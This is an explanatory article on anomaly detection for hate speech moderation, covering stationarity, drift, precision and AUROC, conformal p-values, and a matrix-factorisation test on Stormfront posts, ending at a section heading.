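# The stationarity assumption in anomaly detection, and what language change does to hate speech detectors

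## Anomaly detection, hate speech and stationarity: what the terms mean

Anomaly detection is a family of statistical and machine learning methods for finding observations that differ from what is normal. Banks use it to catch fraudulent card payments, and network operators use it to catch intruders. Moderators can also try it on hate speech in online comments. Most comments are harmless, so a program with a statistical model of ordinary comments might pick out hateful ones because they differ from it. Because the program learns from past comments and then scores new ones, it relies on the statistical properties of ordinary comments staying the same over time, which statisticians call stationarity.

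Suppose a newspaper builds an anomaly detector from its 2019 reader comments and is still running it in April 2020, when readers are writing about *Maskenpflicht* (the duty to wear a mask), *Hamsterkauf* (panic buying) and lockdowns. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, counted such words in the comments of a large German newspaper. "Corona", which they list among the words that first appeared from November 2019 on, occurred 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April. A reader who asks where to buy masks has written nothing hateful, but the detector may flag the question because it is very unusual by the standards of 2019. That false alarm is hypothetical. Justen and colleagues tested supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples of both abusive and acceptable comments, and most of the measured evidence on language change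 and hate speech also comes from such classifiers.

### Anomaly, baseline, score and threshold

An anomaly, as Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define it, is an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". They make this precise with probability. Let $p^+(x)$ be the probability density of normal data at the point $x$. The anomalies are the points where that density is at or below some small value $\tau$:

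$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^+(x) \le \tau\}$$

Nobody knows $p^+$ for human language, so the detector must estimate it from past texts. The stored estimate, $\hat{p}$, is the **baseline**. The detector uses it to compute an **anomaly score** for each new text, which rises as the estimated probability falls. A common choice is the negative logarithm, $s(x) = -\log \hat{p}(x)$. The operator then picks a **threshold**, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. One way is to score a batch of past normal texts and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 1%, scores above it.

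A toy detector that scores a comment by averaging the negative log probability of its words shows what goes wrong in the newspaper's case. If a comment has ten words and each makes up one in 1,000 of the words in the baseline, each word scores $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$, so the comment also scores 6.9. If three of those words are replaced with words that never occurred in the training period, to which the detector assigns a probability of one in a million, those three score 13.8 each and the average rises to 9.0. With the threshold at 8, the detector flags only the second comment, and it does so whether the new words are slurs or words like *Maskenpflicht*.

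Many recent detectors replace word counts with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar content tend to have embeddings that are close together. A detector can then score a new text by the distance from its embedding to the nearest ones in the training data. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared eight scoring methods on such embeddings.

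In the textbook case every training text is normal, but someone would have to read the texts to make sure of that. Ruff and colleagues treat unlabelled data with a few undetected anomalies as the usual situation. The training distribution is then a mixture, $(1-\eta)\,p^+ + \eta\,p^-$, where $p^-$ describes the anomalies and $\eta$ is their share. Cao and colleagues used such a mixture. They gave the detectors all 4,287 texts in their hate speech set, 124 of them hateful, without labels.

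A supervised classifier needs labels for both classes. When the labelled examples represent both well, Ruff and colleagues no longer count the task as anomaly detection in the strict sense, because the model learns a boundary between two known groups. An anomaly detector learns from only one group and treats anything far from it as suspect. When vocabulary changes, a classifier whose input is a fixed list of words ignores any word outside the list, so it can miss new abuse. In the toy detector above, such a word raises the anomaly score, so it can cause a false alarm. A measured decline in a classifier's performance is evidence that language has changed in ways that matter, but weak evidence about how many false alarms an anomaly detector would raise.

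Some authors distinguish anomalies from outliers and novelties. Ruff and colleagues illustrate this with cats as the normal data. A dog is then an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier, and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. In a comment section, the anomaly might be a racist tirade, the outlier a remark on beekeeping, and the novelty the first question about masks. Ruff and colleagues point out that the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. A moderator cannot tell from a high score alone which of the three a comment is.

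### What counts as hate speech

Researchers often define hate speech as any communication that disparages a person or group on the basis of a characteristic such as race, colour, ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, nationality or religion. Nockleby proposed this definition in 2000, and *A Survey on Hate Speech Detection using Natural Language Processing*, by Schmidt and Wiegand, gives it as the common one. "Hate speech" is also used as an umbrella term for many kinds of insulting content, and many datasets are just as broad. The German newspaper's labels, for example, record whether a moderator rejected a comment, so they cover racist and sexist comments along with anything else the moderators found unfit to publish.

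Platforms write their own definitions of hate speech. Meta's covers direct attacks on people on the basis of protected characteristics, but not attacks on concepts or institutions (quoted in *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, 2024). In *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024) collected 493 definitions from laws, platform policies, research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia, and found that they differ widely in the targets, intentions and acts they name. In their example, a sentence that calls collectivists by a homophobic slur is hate speech under a definition that covers sexual orientation and political opinion, but not under one that omits both. The same problem affects real datasets. One collection of Levantine Arabic tweets uses Nockleby's definition, which includes gender and sexual orientation, while the Syrian,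 Jordanian and Israeli legal definitions that Korre and colleagues compare it with include neither.

Definitions of hate speech also differ in their focus, which is typically the speaker's intention, the content and form of the speech, or its effect on the victim (*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, 2025). A detector that receives only text has direct access to the content and form, but must infer the intention and effect.

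Hate speech datasets do not always come with a definition of hate speech. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages and found that 71 use an earlier definition, 41 use one written by their creators, and 23 have no reported definition. Two test results on "hate speech" can therefore concern different things, and a drop in performance from an older dataset to a newer one may come from differences in definition as much as from changes in language.

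### Stationarity

The word comes from the study of time series, that is, of measurements in order of time, such as the share of each day's comments that mention masks. Write $X_t$ for the measurement on day $t$. The series is **strictly stationary**, in the definition that MathWorld's *Stationary Time Series* gives, if the joint distribution of

$$(X_{t_1}, \dots, X_{t_m}) \quad\text{and}\quad (X_{t_1+h}, \dots, X_{t_m+h})$$

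is the same for every number of days $m$, every choice of days and every shift $h$. Someone who received a stretch of the series without its dates could not tell from the statistics which year it came from.

Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* calls this too strict for day-to-day use. The usual substitute is **weak stationarity**, which concerns only averages and covariances. The series must have finite variance and satisfy

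$$E[X_t] = \mu, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(X_t, X_{t+h}) = \gamma(h).$$

A weakly stationary series has a constant mean, and the covariance between its values on two days depends only on the lag $h$ between them. A strictly stationary series with finite variance is also weakly stationary. The reverse does not always hold, because the shape of a distribution can change while its mean and covariances stay the same. The share of comments that mention masks is neither strictly nor weakly stationary in 2020, because its mean jumps.

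Hate speech detection uses labelled texts and compares two periods, so it needs a looser sense of the term. From here on, "stationarity" means that the texts a detector classifies in use come from the same distribution as the texts it was trained on. This condition is weaker than strict stationarity because it doesn't restrict how one day's comments relate to the next day's. It is stronger than weak stationarity of any single measurement, such as comment length, because the average comment could stay at forty words for years while every topic changed.

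### What can drift

Let $x$ be a text and $y$ its label, with $y=1$ for hateful and $y=0$ for not hateful. The subscript $t$ marks the time:

- $p_t(x)$ is the distribution of texts at time $t$.
- $p_t(y \mid x)$ is the distribution of labels for a given text.
- $p_t(y)$ is the distribution of labels over all texts, and $p_t(y=1)$ is the **prevalence**, the share of all texts that are hateful.

Stationarity in the looser sense means that the joint distribution $p_t(x, y)$ is the same in training and in use. **Drift** is any change in it. Four things can change:

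| What changes | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speech | $p_t(x \mid y=0)$ | Readers begin to discuss masks and lockdowns |
| Hateful speech | $p_t(x \mid y=1)$ | Abusers begin to blame an ethnic group for the virus |
| Labelling | $p_t(y \mid x)$ | A platform rewrites its rules and now permits an insult it used to remove |
| Prevalence | $p_t(y)$ | After a terrorist attack, the share of hateful comments doubles for a week |

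The labelling example resembles real events. Wang and colleagues note that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech. Labelling can also drift when the rules stay the same. Justen and colleagues mention "sick" and "wicked", once negative words that can now express praise, and a comment containing one of them may need a different label than it did twenty years ago. *Hatevolution* (2025) separates such shifts in meaning, topic or polarity from the arrival of new vocabulary such as "long covid". The distinction is useful in anomaly detection because a new word is likely to raise the anomaly score, whereas an old word with a new meaning may leave it unchanged.

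Justen and colleagues use the common terms *real drift* for a change in $p_t(y \mid x)$ and *virtual drift* for a change in $p_t(x)$ alone, and they class changes in prevalence as virtual drift. That is not quite right for ambiguous texts, because a change in prevalence can also change $p_t(y \mid x)$, even when abusers write and moderators judge as before. If a phrase is ten times as frequent in hateful comments as in others, then by Bayes' rule a comment with the phrase has a 34% probability of being hateful when the prevalence is 5%, and a 53% probability when it is 10%. The four rows of the table are therefore possible causes, and one cause can change several of the distributions at once.

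Drift can also be **gradual**, as when slang comes and goes over months or years, or **abrupt**, as when the pandemic vocabulary arrived within weeks.

### Measures of performance

Suppose a detector has scored 1,000 comments, and people have read them all and labelled 50 as hateful. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not hateful | 95 | 855 | 950 |
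| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The **false alarm rate** is the share of non-hateful texts that the detector flags, here 95 / 950 = 10%. **Recall** is the share of hateful texts that it flags, 30 / 50 = 60%. **Precision** is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, 30 / 125 = 24%, so a moderator checking the alerts finds about one hateful comment in every four. Accuracy is of little use here because a program that never flagged anything would get 95% of the comments right, more than the detector's 88.5%.

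A detector's precision depends on the prevalence of hate speech, even when its recall and false alarm rate stay the same. *Hate Speech Detection Using Cross-Platform Social Media Data In English and German* (2024) includes a dataset of 1,892 English YouTube comments, 37% of them hateful. At that prevalence, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of 78%. Research datasets often contain a high proportion of hate speech because of how their creators gather texts. Wang and colleagues found that 73 of their 135 datasets used keyword searches to select texts. Precision measured on such a dataset is a poor estimate of precision in a comment section where one comment in twenty is hateful.

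**F1** combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.24 \times 0.60}{0.24 + 0.60} \approx 0.34$$

Some authors report the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful classes. In the table, the non-hateful class has an F1 of 0.94, which brings the average to 0.64, nearly twice the F1 for the hateful class alone. The F1 values of Justen and colleagues are probably averages of this kind, because they do not equal the harmonic mean of the precision and recall printed next to them.

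Unlike the measures so far, **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on where the operator put the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful text scores above a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and random scores would give 0.5. The table gives only a range for the AUROC. In 54% of pairs of a hateful and a normal text (0.6 × 0.9), only the hateful text is above the threshold, so it scores higher. In 4%, only the normal text is above the threshold, so the normal text scores higher. In the remaining 42%, both texts are on the same side, and the table doesn't show which scores higher. The AUROC is therefore between 0.54 and 0.96, and it is 0.75 if the undecided pairs split evenly.

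AUROC depends only on how comments are ranked, so it can hide the failure in the newspaper's case. If new vocabulary raised every comment's score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but the false alarm rate at the old threshold could rise steeply.

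## Find what the detector assumes will stay the same

The textbook *Anomaly Detection Principles and Algorithms* (Mehrotra, Mohan and Huang, Springer, 2017) calls stationarity the "primary assumption of normal behavior". Under this assumption, the processes behind the data have not changed significantly, so the statistics of the past "continue to characterize the system in the future".

This definition is looser than those used in time series analysis. "Significantly" allows small changes, and the paper then mentions data with long-term trends, such as rising human lifespans, and data with cycles. Its examples are mostly numerical, such as card payments, sales and heart readings, and it contains little about language.

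*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2007; revised version in *ACM Computing Surveys*, 2009) warns that normal behaviour keeps evolving in many domains, so a current notion of it may not hold in the future. The survey also notes that people typically add a novel pattern to the model of normal behaviour once they have detected it. The newspaper's detector has no such step, so if its baseline dates from 2019, a question about masks gets the same high score in May 2020 as in March.

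Mehrotra and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a coin that tends to repeat its last result. After heads, it lands heads again with a probability of 0.8. If a player swaps in a fair coin for a few tosses, those tosses are an anomaly, but if the player keeps using the fair coin, they are not, and the model is out of date. On the day of the swap, nobody can tell whether the change will last, and the newspaper had the same problem in March 2020.

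The claim that a detector "assumes stationarity" is too vague to check. Anyone evaluating a detector needs to know which of its parts stay fixed after training, and that depends on how it computes the anomaly score.

### Five ways to compute the score

The five methods below are all anomaly detectors, shown with their standard formulas. The formulas don't establish how well any of the methods detects hate speech.

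**Density estimation** uses the score from the previous section, $-\log \hat{p}(x)$. In the simplest case, the detector fits a normal distribution to one measurement, such as the number of words in a comment:

$$s(x) = -\log \hat{p}(x) = \frac{(x-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

Training fixes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. If comments in 2019 averaged 40 words with a standard deviation of 15, a comment of 40 words scores 3.6 and one of 70 words scores 5.6. If the newspaper then raises its length limit and the average comment grows to 70 words, a comment of average length will score 5.6 until someone refits the distribution. With embeddings, $\mu$ becomes a vector and $\sigma^2$ a matrix of variances and covariances, but training fixes them in the same way.

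**Nearest-neighbour** methods don't fit a distribution. The detector stores the training texts and measures how far a new text is from the closest ones:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z \in N_k(x)} d(x,z)$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ stored texts nearest to $x$, and $d$ is a distance between embeddings. The thousandth question about masks scores as high as an identical first one, because none of the 999 before it were added to the store. Mehrotra and colleagues also describe methods that compare each point with the entire data set, which an operator could use to score a whole month's comments against each other. The mask questions would then score low because they would be each other's neighbours, but a thousand copies of the same slur would score low for the same reason.

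A **one-class support vector machine** draws a boundary around the training texts. A common version uses the score

$$s(x) = \rho - \sum_i a_i K(x_i, x), \qquad K(x_i,x) = e^{-c\lVert x_i - x\rVert^2}$$

and flags a text when the score is above zero. The function $K$ measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training chooses the offset $\rho$ and the weights $a_i$, which are zero for texts well inside the boundary. Before training, the operator sets a number $\nu$ between 0 and 1, which is an upper limit on the share of training texts that may fall outside the boundary. A guess about how many anomalies the past contained thus helps to determine where the boundary runs.

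This version of the score cannot exceed $\rho$, because the sum cannot fall below zero. A question about masks and a racist tirade that are both far from everything in the training data get almost the same score, so raising the threshold will not separate them.

Methods based on **reconstruction error** compress a text and then try to restore it:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - g(f(x)) \rVert^2$$

The function $f$ turns the text's vector into a shorter list of numbers, and $g$ turns that list back into a full vector. In an autoencoder, both functions are neural networks. In matrix factorisation, the detector approximates a text's word counts with a mixture of a few fixed patterns of words. Both methods are trained to find patterns that reconstruct past texts with little error.

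Suppose that readers in 2019 mentioned masks only when they wrote about carnival, and that the detector keeps one number for each comment, the strength of the joint pattern "mask and carnival". It represents a comment with both words as $(1,1)$ and restores it exactly, so the error is 0. A comment from April 2020 that mentions masks but not carnival is $(1,0)$. The closest the detector can get is $(0.5, 0.5)$, with an error of $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. The error rises because a familiar word appears without its usual companion. The new word *Maskenpflicht* may add nothing to the error, because a vector with places only for words on a 2019 list would leave it out.

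**Language-model surprise** is the average negative log probability per word, given the words before it:

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The toy detector in the previous section scored each word on its own. A language model uses context, so a familiar word in an unfamiliar place also raises the score. Suppose a model trained on text from 2019 gives "masks" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after "Where can I buy", while a model trained on text from April 2020 gives it 1 in 20. The word adds 9.2 to the sum under the older model and 3.0 under the newer one. Most current language models also split rare words into pieces. *Maskenpflicht* might become *Masken* and *pflicht*, which are both ordinary German, so the new compound would be less surprising than an unfamiliar string of letters.

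An operator who uses a ready-made language model also depends on the texts its developers chose to train it on and the period those texts come from. The model's score reflects how probable a comment is in, say, general web text up to 2023, which may differ from how typical it is of the newspaper's readers.

### The parts that stay frozen

| Method | Vocabulary or embedding | Baseline | Threshold and assumed share of anomalies |
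|---|---|---|---|
| Density estimation | The measurements or the embedding model | The fitted parameters, such as $\mu$ and $\sigma$ | The operator picks a cut-off from past scores |
| Nearest neighbours | The embedding model and the distance $d$ | The stored texts | The operator picks a cut-off from past scores |
| One-class support vector machine | The embedding model and the function $K$ | The weights $a_i$ and their texts | The operator sets $\nu$ before training, and training sets $\rho$ |
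| Reconstruction error | The word list or the embedding model | The functions $f$ and $g$ | The operator picks a cut-off from past scores |
| Language-model surprise | The list of words or word pieces | The model's parameters $\theta$ | The operator picks a cut-off from past scores |

The assumed share of anomalies also matters for methods without $\nu$. If the training texts have no labels, the operator often guesses what share of them is anomalous and sets the threshold so that this share scores above it. For the hate speech set of Cao and colleagues, a well-informed guess would be 3%, but the texts with the top 3% of scores might not be the hateful ones. The threshold is also based on past texts, so it will flag 3% of next year's comments only if their scores are distributed like last year's.

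These parts can go out of date separately. An embedding model trained before 2020 may place "Corona" near other beer brands, and it will still do so even if the operator replaces all the stored comments with new ones. Moving only the threshold can restore the old false alarm rate, but the detector will rank the comments as it did before.

### The conformal p-value

A moderator cannot tell from a threshold of 8 how many harmless comments the detector will flag. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) criticizes standard methods in general because the false alarm rate at a given threshold is typically unclear until the system is in use. Conformal methods address this problem by converting the score into a rank among past scores. They work with any of the five scores above, and they make it possible to state exactly what has to stay the same.

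The operator sets aside $n$ normal texts that played no part in training, called the calibration texts, and scores them. Write $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for these scores and $s_{n+1}$ for the score of a new text. The **conformal p-value** of the new text is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : s_i \ge s_{n+1}\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration texts that score at least as high as the new one. (*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) uses scores for which low values are suspicious, so the count there runs the other way.) The detector flags the text if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate that the operator is willing to accept.

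With 999 calibration texts and $\alpha = 1\%$, the detector flags a new text if at most nine calibration texts score at least as high, since $(1+9)/1{,}000 = 0.01$.

The guarantee requires the calibration texts and the new normal text to be **exchangeable**. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines this as a joint distribution that stays the same however one reorders the sequence. The proof is then short:

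1. If every order of the 1,000 texts is equally probable, the new text is equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest.
2. It therefore has a probability of 10 in 1,000 of being among the ten highest. Ties can only lower the chance of a flag, because the count includes scores equal to the new one.
3. So the detector flags a new normal text with a probability of at most 1%.

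If there are no ties, the probability is exactly $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor/(n+1)$ for any $\alpha$, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states this as a pair of bounds, with $\alpha$ as the upper one. The argument holds however good or bad the score is. A detector that scored comments at random would also flag at most 1% of the normal ones, but it would flag only about 1% of the hateful ones.

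With 50 calibration texts, the lowest possible p-value is $1/51$, or about 2%, so a detector with $\alpha = 1\%$ would never flag anything. The 1% false alarm rate is an average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn. If the texts are independent and there are no ties, about 95% of samples of 999 texts give a false alarm rate between 0.5% and 1.7%.

Independent texts from one unchanging distribution are exchangeable, but strict stationarity alone doesn't guarantee exchangeability. For example, replies in a heated thread resemble the comments just before them, and shuffling the comments would destroy that pattern even if it were the same every year.

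### Where the proof breaks under drift

Drift breaks step 1. If normal comments in April 2020 tend to score higher than those in the 2019 calibration sample, a new comment is more likely to land near the top than near the bottom. In the extreme case, every new comment scores above all 999 old ones. Each then gets a p-value of 0.1%, so the detector flags them all, even though its nominal false alarm rate is still 1%. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) states that a distribution that shifts over time violates the assumption behind conformal methods.

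How much of the guarantee is lost depends on how far the scores have moved. Let $d_{TV}$ be the total variation distance between the old and the new distribution of normal scores, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The score is above the cut-off" is one such event. If the new text is independent of the calibration sample, then

$$\text{false alarm rate} \le \alpha + d_{TV}$$

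With $\alpha = 1\%$ and a distance of 0.05, the rate could reach 6%. It could also fall below 1%, because the bound covers the worst case and drift can lower scores as well as raise them.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same inequality for prediction sets. A prediction set is a set of values that should contain the next observation with a chosen probability, called its coverage. The texts that a conformal detector leaves unflagged form such a set, so a loss of coverage means more false alarms. According to the paper, estimating the total variation distance is impractical without the densities of both distributions. The inequality is therefore more useful for understanding what can go wrong than for predicting next month's false alarms.

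### What the false alarm rate actually needs

The bound involves only the scores of normal texts, so full stationarity is more than the false alarm rate requires. Four conditions, from the strongest to the weakest, make this clear:

1. The joint distribution of texts and labels, $p_t(x,y)$, stays the same.
2. The distribution of normal texts, $p_t(x \mid y=0)$, stays the same.
3. The distribution of the scores of normal texts stays the same.
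4. The share of normal texts that score above the threshold stays the same.

Each condition implies the next, but is not implied by it. The fourth is simply that the false alarm rate is constant at one threshold. The third, that calibration texts and new normal texts have the same distribution of scores, guarantees a constant rate at every threshold. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* relies on this third condition.

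The toy detector shows how much can change while the third condition holds. It gives any word that makes up one in 1,000 of the words in its baseline a score of 6.9, whatever the word means. If readers switch from "coach" to "minister", and both words had that frequency in 2019, the score stays at 6.9. An election could therefore replace the football season as the main topic without causing extra false alarms. The pandemic was different because its vocabulary was rare or absent in 2019.

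Hateful speech and its prevalence can also change completely without affecting the false alarm rate, so a constant rate does not mean the detector still works. Recall falls if abusers switch to common words, and precision falls if hateful speech becomes rarer.

Labelling drift can break the third condition even when nobody writes differently. When a platform permits an insult that it used to remove, comments with that insult then count as normal, and if the detector gives them high scores, the false alarm rate rises immediately.

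The guarantee also depends on the calibration texts being normal. Suppose ten of the 999 are hateful and score higher than all the others. A new normal comment must then outscore all 989 normal calibration texts to be among the ten highest scores. The probability of this is at most 1 in 990, so the operator asked for a false alarm rate of 1% but gets about 0.1% or less. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why such p-values are conservative, meaning higher than they should be. New hateful comments also need higher scores to be flagged, so recall falls.

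### Models of trend and season

A detector can allow for predictable changes. In one example from Mehrotra and colleagues, a retailer's sales grow by about 2% a year and roughly double from November to December. December sales no higher than November's are an anomaly, even though the same figure would be ordinary in any other month. Chandola and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly. In their example, spending $1,000 in a week is normal for a shopper at Christmas but suspicious in July.

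A simple model of this kind for a daily measurement $X_t$ is

$$X_t = a + bt + c_{m(t)} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $b$ is the trend, $c_{m(t)}$ is the usual deviation for the month or season of day $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The anomaly score is the gap between the measurement and its prediction, divided by $\sigma$. A newspaper could use this for the daily share of comments that mention snow. A high share in January would get a low score because the model expects it.

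ARIMA models, which Mehrotra and colleagues also cover, can remove a steady trend by taking the differences $X_t - X_{t-1}$. They then predict each difference from earlier differences and prediction errors. Here too, the level of the series may drift, but the rule that produces the changes must stay the same.

These models score whole days, but a moderator has to judge individual comments. One way to apply the models to comments is to predict the average score of normal comments for each day and subtract any predicted rise from every comment's score. If slang pushes all scores up by 0.1 a month, the adjusted scores keep the same distribution, and the third condition holds again.

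Subtracting the predicted rise in the average score fails when only some of the comments change. In the toy detector, an ordinary comment scores 6.9, and one with three new words scores 9.0. If a fifth of normal comments contain three new words, the average rises by 0.42. Even if the operator predicts that rise perfectly and subtracts it, the comments with new words still score 8.6, above the threshold of 8, and the detector flags them all. The other normal comments now score 6.5, which is too low, and a hateful comment in familiar words also scores 0.42 too low.

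A model of trend and season therefore still assumes that the slope, the shape of the season, the size of the noise and the choice of what to measure will stay the same. It could not have learned from earlier springs what to expect in April 2020. Even quite elaborate time-series detectors have this limit. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes one that looks for attacks in data recorded every ten seconds. Its score emphasises sudden increases and responds less to slow shifts, but its threshold comes from a set of calibration periods assumed to be normal. At the chosen $\alpha$ of 0.1%, the expected rate is about one false alarm every three hours, provided conditions stay nominal.

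Another way to relax the assumption is to give some calibration texts more weight than others. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) proves a false alarm guarantee for a weighted threshold that does not need exchangeability. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that prediction sets lose little coverage if the weight of each observation shrinks with its age and the distribution moves only a little at each step. After an abrupt change, the loss is small only once many new observations have arrived. For the newspaper, the guarantee would therefore be weakest in the first weeks of the pandemic, when the new words were arriving fastest.

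Weighting has a drawback as well. Some methods give more weight to calibration texts that resemble the current ones. When few do, the total weight of the calibration sample is small. Suppose it adds up to 20 and the new text has a weight of 1. The lowest possible p-value is then $1/21$, or 4.8%, so a detector with $\alpha = 1\%$ cannot flag any text, however extreme. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* calls this resolution collapse. The usual remedy adds random noise to the p-values, so the same text may trigger an alert on one run and not on the next.

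## Check whether hate speech is anomalous in the first place

A conformal detector keeps its false alarm guarantee even if it scores comments at random. To catch hate speech, it must also score hateful comments higher than harmless ones. An operator should check this before worrying about drift, because a detector that cannot separate the two in 2019 is unlikely to do better in 2020.

### Arguments for and against

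Barrett, Kingan and colleagues (2022), in *A Lightweight yet Robust Approach to Textual Anomaly Detection*, argue that hate speech fits the definition of an anomaly better than that of a class, because it is rare in large social media feeds and has no single theme. Collecting labelled examples also takes a lot of reading. If 1% of comments are hateful, a team must read about 100,000 random comments to find 1,000 hateful ones. An anomaly detector can be trained without hateful examples, although testing it still requires some. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, add that a filter built from known harms must be extended for every new kind of attack, while a model of acceptable text needs no list of attacks.

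The first objection is that most unusual text is harmless. Suppose that 1% of comments are hateful, and that half of the hateful comments but only 5% of the harmless ones are unusual. Then 10,000 comments would include 50 unusual hateful ones and 495 unusual harmless ones, so only about 9% of the unusual comments would be hateful. The real share could be lower, since text can be unusual in many ways. *AD-NLP* (Bejan, Manolache and Popescu, 2023) distinguishes anomalies of syntax, topic, figurative language and style, and a harmless comment can have any of them.

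Hate speech can also use common words. Cao and colleagues give the example of a tweet that says "#metoo are all racist!" Its embedding lies in the middle of the normal tweets, and nobody can tell without context whether it is hate speech. Finally, hate speech can be common in its community. If forum members trade slurs every day, an unlabelled baseline from that forum will contain them, and the detector will give them low anomaly scores.

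The disagreement comes down to the shape of $p^-(x)$, the distribution of hateful text. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the ranking that catches the most hateful texts at any given false alarm rate is the one by the ratio $p^-(x)/p^+(x)$. In logarithms, this is

$$\log p^-(x) - \log p^+(x)$$

An ideal density-based anomaly detector uses only the second term. Leaving out the first does not matter if $p^-(x)$ is the same for every text, that is, if hate speech is equally likely to take any form. The case for anomaly detection therefore depends on hate speech being varied, and rarity alone is not enough.

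In an invented example, a remark on beekeeping has a probability of one in 10 million among normal comments and one in 100 million among hateful ones. "They should all go back where they came from" has a probability of one in a million among normal comments and one in 10,000 among hateful ones. The anomaly scores are 16.1 for the beekeeping remark and 13.8 for the other comment, so the detector ranks the beekeeping remark as more anomalous. Dividing each comment's probability among hateful comments by its probability among normal ones gives 0.1 and 100, which reverses the ranking.

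### Matrix factorisation on Stormfront posts

Barrett and colleagues, who work at Bloomberg, tested the idea with two anomaly detectors based on non-negative matrix factorisation, a reconstruction method. They count the words in each post and put the counts in a matrix $A$, with a row for each word and a column for each post. The detector approximates $A$ by a product $WH$. The columns of $W$ are the fixed patterns of words, here called topics, and $H$ records how much of each topic a post contains. No entry in either matrix can be negative, so a post is a sum of topics. A third matrix, $Z$, collects what the topics cannot express. The simpler of the two models, H-NMF, minimises

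$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - WH - Z\rVert_F^2 + \alpha \sum_j \lVert z_j\rVert + \beta \lVert H\rVert_1$$

where $z_j$ is the column of $Z$ for post $j$. The first term penalises whatever neither the topics nor $Z$ account for. The second makes it costly to put anything into $Z$, and the third keeps the number of topics per post small. The anomaly score of a post is the length of its column, $\lVert z_j\rVert$.

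For given topics, the score has a simple form. Let $r_j$ be the part of post $j$ that the topics fail to reconstruct. The minimum is at

$$\lVert z_j\rVert = \max(0,\ \lVert r_j\rVert - \alpha)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a post with a leftover of length 3 scores 2, and a post with a leftover of length 0.8 scores 0. The detector uses raw word counts, so a long post can have a large leftover merely because it contains more words.

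The second model, R-NMF, makes the topics less sensitive to rows that fit badly. It gives a row with error $e_i$ the weight $\exp(-e_i^2/2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, a row with an error of 0.5 keeps 88% of its weight, and one with an error of 3 keeps about 1%. Odd material is therefore more likely to end up in $Z$.

The posts came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. Barrett and colleagues used 9,507 posts labelled "not hateful" as normal text, so "normal" here means the everyday speech of that forum. They mixed in hateful posts from the same forum, which can be close in subject to the normal ones. One "normal" post asks members to advertise a text in their YouTube video descriptions, and one hateful post offers a free e-book about a supposed Zionist plot against Western civilisation. This similarity makes the test harder than one with ordinary news comments as the normal class.

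For comparison, they trained DATE, an anomaly detector based on a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. DATE had previously given the best results on text. The AUROC values were:

| Share of hateful posts | H-NMF | R-NMF | DATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.688 | 0.702 | 0.508 |
| 2.5% | 0.697 | 0.693 | 0.499 |
| 5% | 0.679 | 0.675 | 0.505 |

DATE did no better than chance. On Reuters news stories, where the anomalies were trade articles among articles about company earnings and acquisitions, DATE scored 0.89 to 0.91 and R-NMF scored 0.86 to 0.89. Both methods are evidently much better at finding articles on a different topic than at finding hateful posts among others on similar topics.

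The differences between the two factorisation models are too small to interpret. At a share of 1% there are only about 95 hateful posts, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.03. The gap between these models and DATE is much larger, but the comparison slightly favoured the factorisation models. The published figure for R-NMF is the best of 40 combinations of settings, and the search for H-NMF was wider still. DATE ran with one learning rate and one maximum text length. An operator without labelled hate speech could not have known which settings were best, and should expect an AUROC somewhat below 0.70.

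Barrett and colleagues drew the hateful posts at random and did not order any posts by date. The factorisation learns its topics from the same posts that it scores, so the test contains no unseen words. The AUROC of 0.70 therefore measures performance without drift between training and use.

### What an AUROC of 0.70 means for a moderator

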